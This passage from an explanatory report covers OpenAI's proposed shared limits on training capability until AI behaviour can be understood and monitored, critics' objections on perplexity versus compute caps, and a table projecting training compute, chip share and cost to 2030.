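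Under the proposed "common limits", developers would commit not to pass an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders said on 30 November that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improved. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

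Critics raised practical objections within hours. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a limit on pretraining would leave post-training unrestricted and that algorithms would keep improving. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute. Tenobrus of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

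A compute cap would hold the largest training run at a fixed size while models kept improving through better algorithms. A perplexity limit would instead fix predictive ability. If algorithms improved 3x per year, the compute needed to reach that limit would fall by two-thirds every year, and the largest permitted pretraining run would shrink with it. Developers would then have a strong incentive to use their spare chips for reinforcement learning. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's proposal had no agreed threshold, and neither company had committed to a ceiling on compute.

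### Three paths to 2030

The projections below start from GPT-6 Astra's reported 10^27 FLOP. If that figure is wrong by a factor of three, every FLOP projection is wrong by the same factor. Epoch AI judged a training run of 2 x 10^29 FLOP feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach that level around the start of 2030 if it grows 5x per year, in mid-2030 at 4x, and in mid-2032 at 2.5x.

If training runs stopped getting longer, larger and faster clusters would increase training compute by roughly 2.5x per year. The last two columns assume that run length and number format stay the same, that the world's capacity grows 2.5x per year, and that compute per dollar improves 1.44x per year, as it did between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would halve the share of chips needed, and extending the run from 110 days to 8.6 months would cut the remaining share by more than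 half.

| Growth per year | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | Share of world's AI chips, 2030 | Cost of run, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 10^27 | 5 x 10^27 | 2.5 x 10^28 | 1.3 x 10^29 | 6 x 10^29 | 12% | $95 billion |
| 4x | 10^27 | 4 x 10^27 | 1.6 x 10^28 | 6 x 10^28 | 3 x 10^29 | 5% | $40 billion |
| 2.5x | 10^27 | 2.5 x 10^27 | 6 x 10^27 | 1.6 x 10^28 | 4 x 10^28 | 0.8% | $6 billion |
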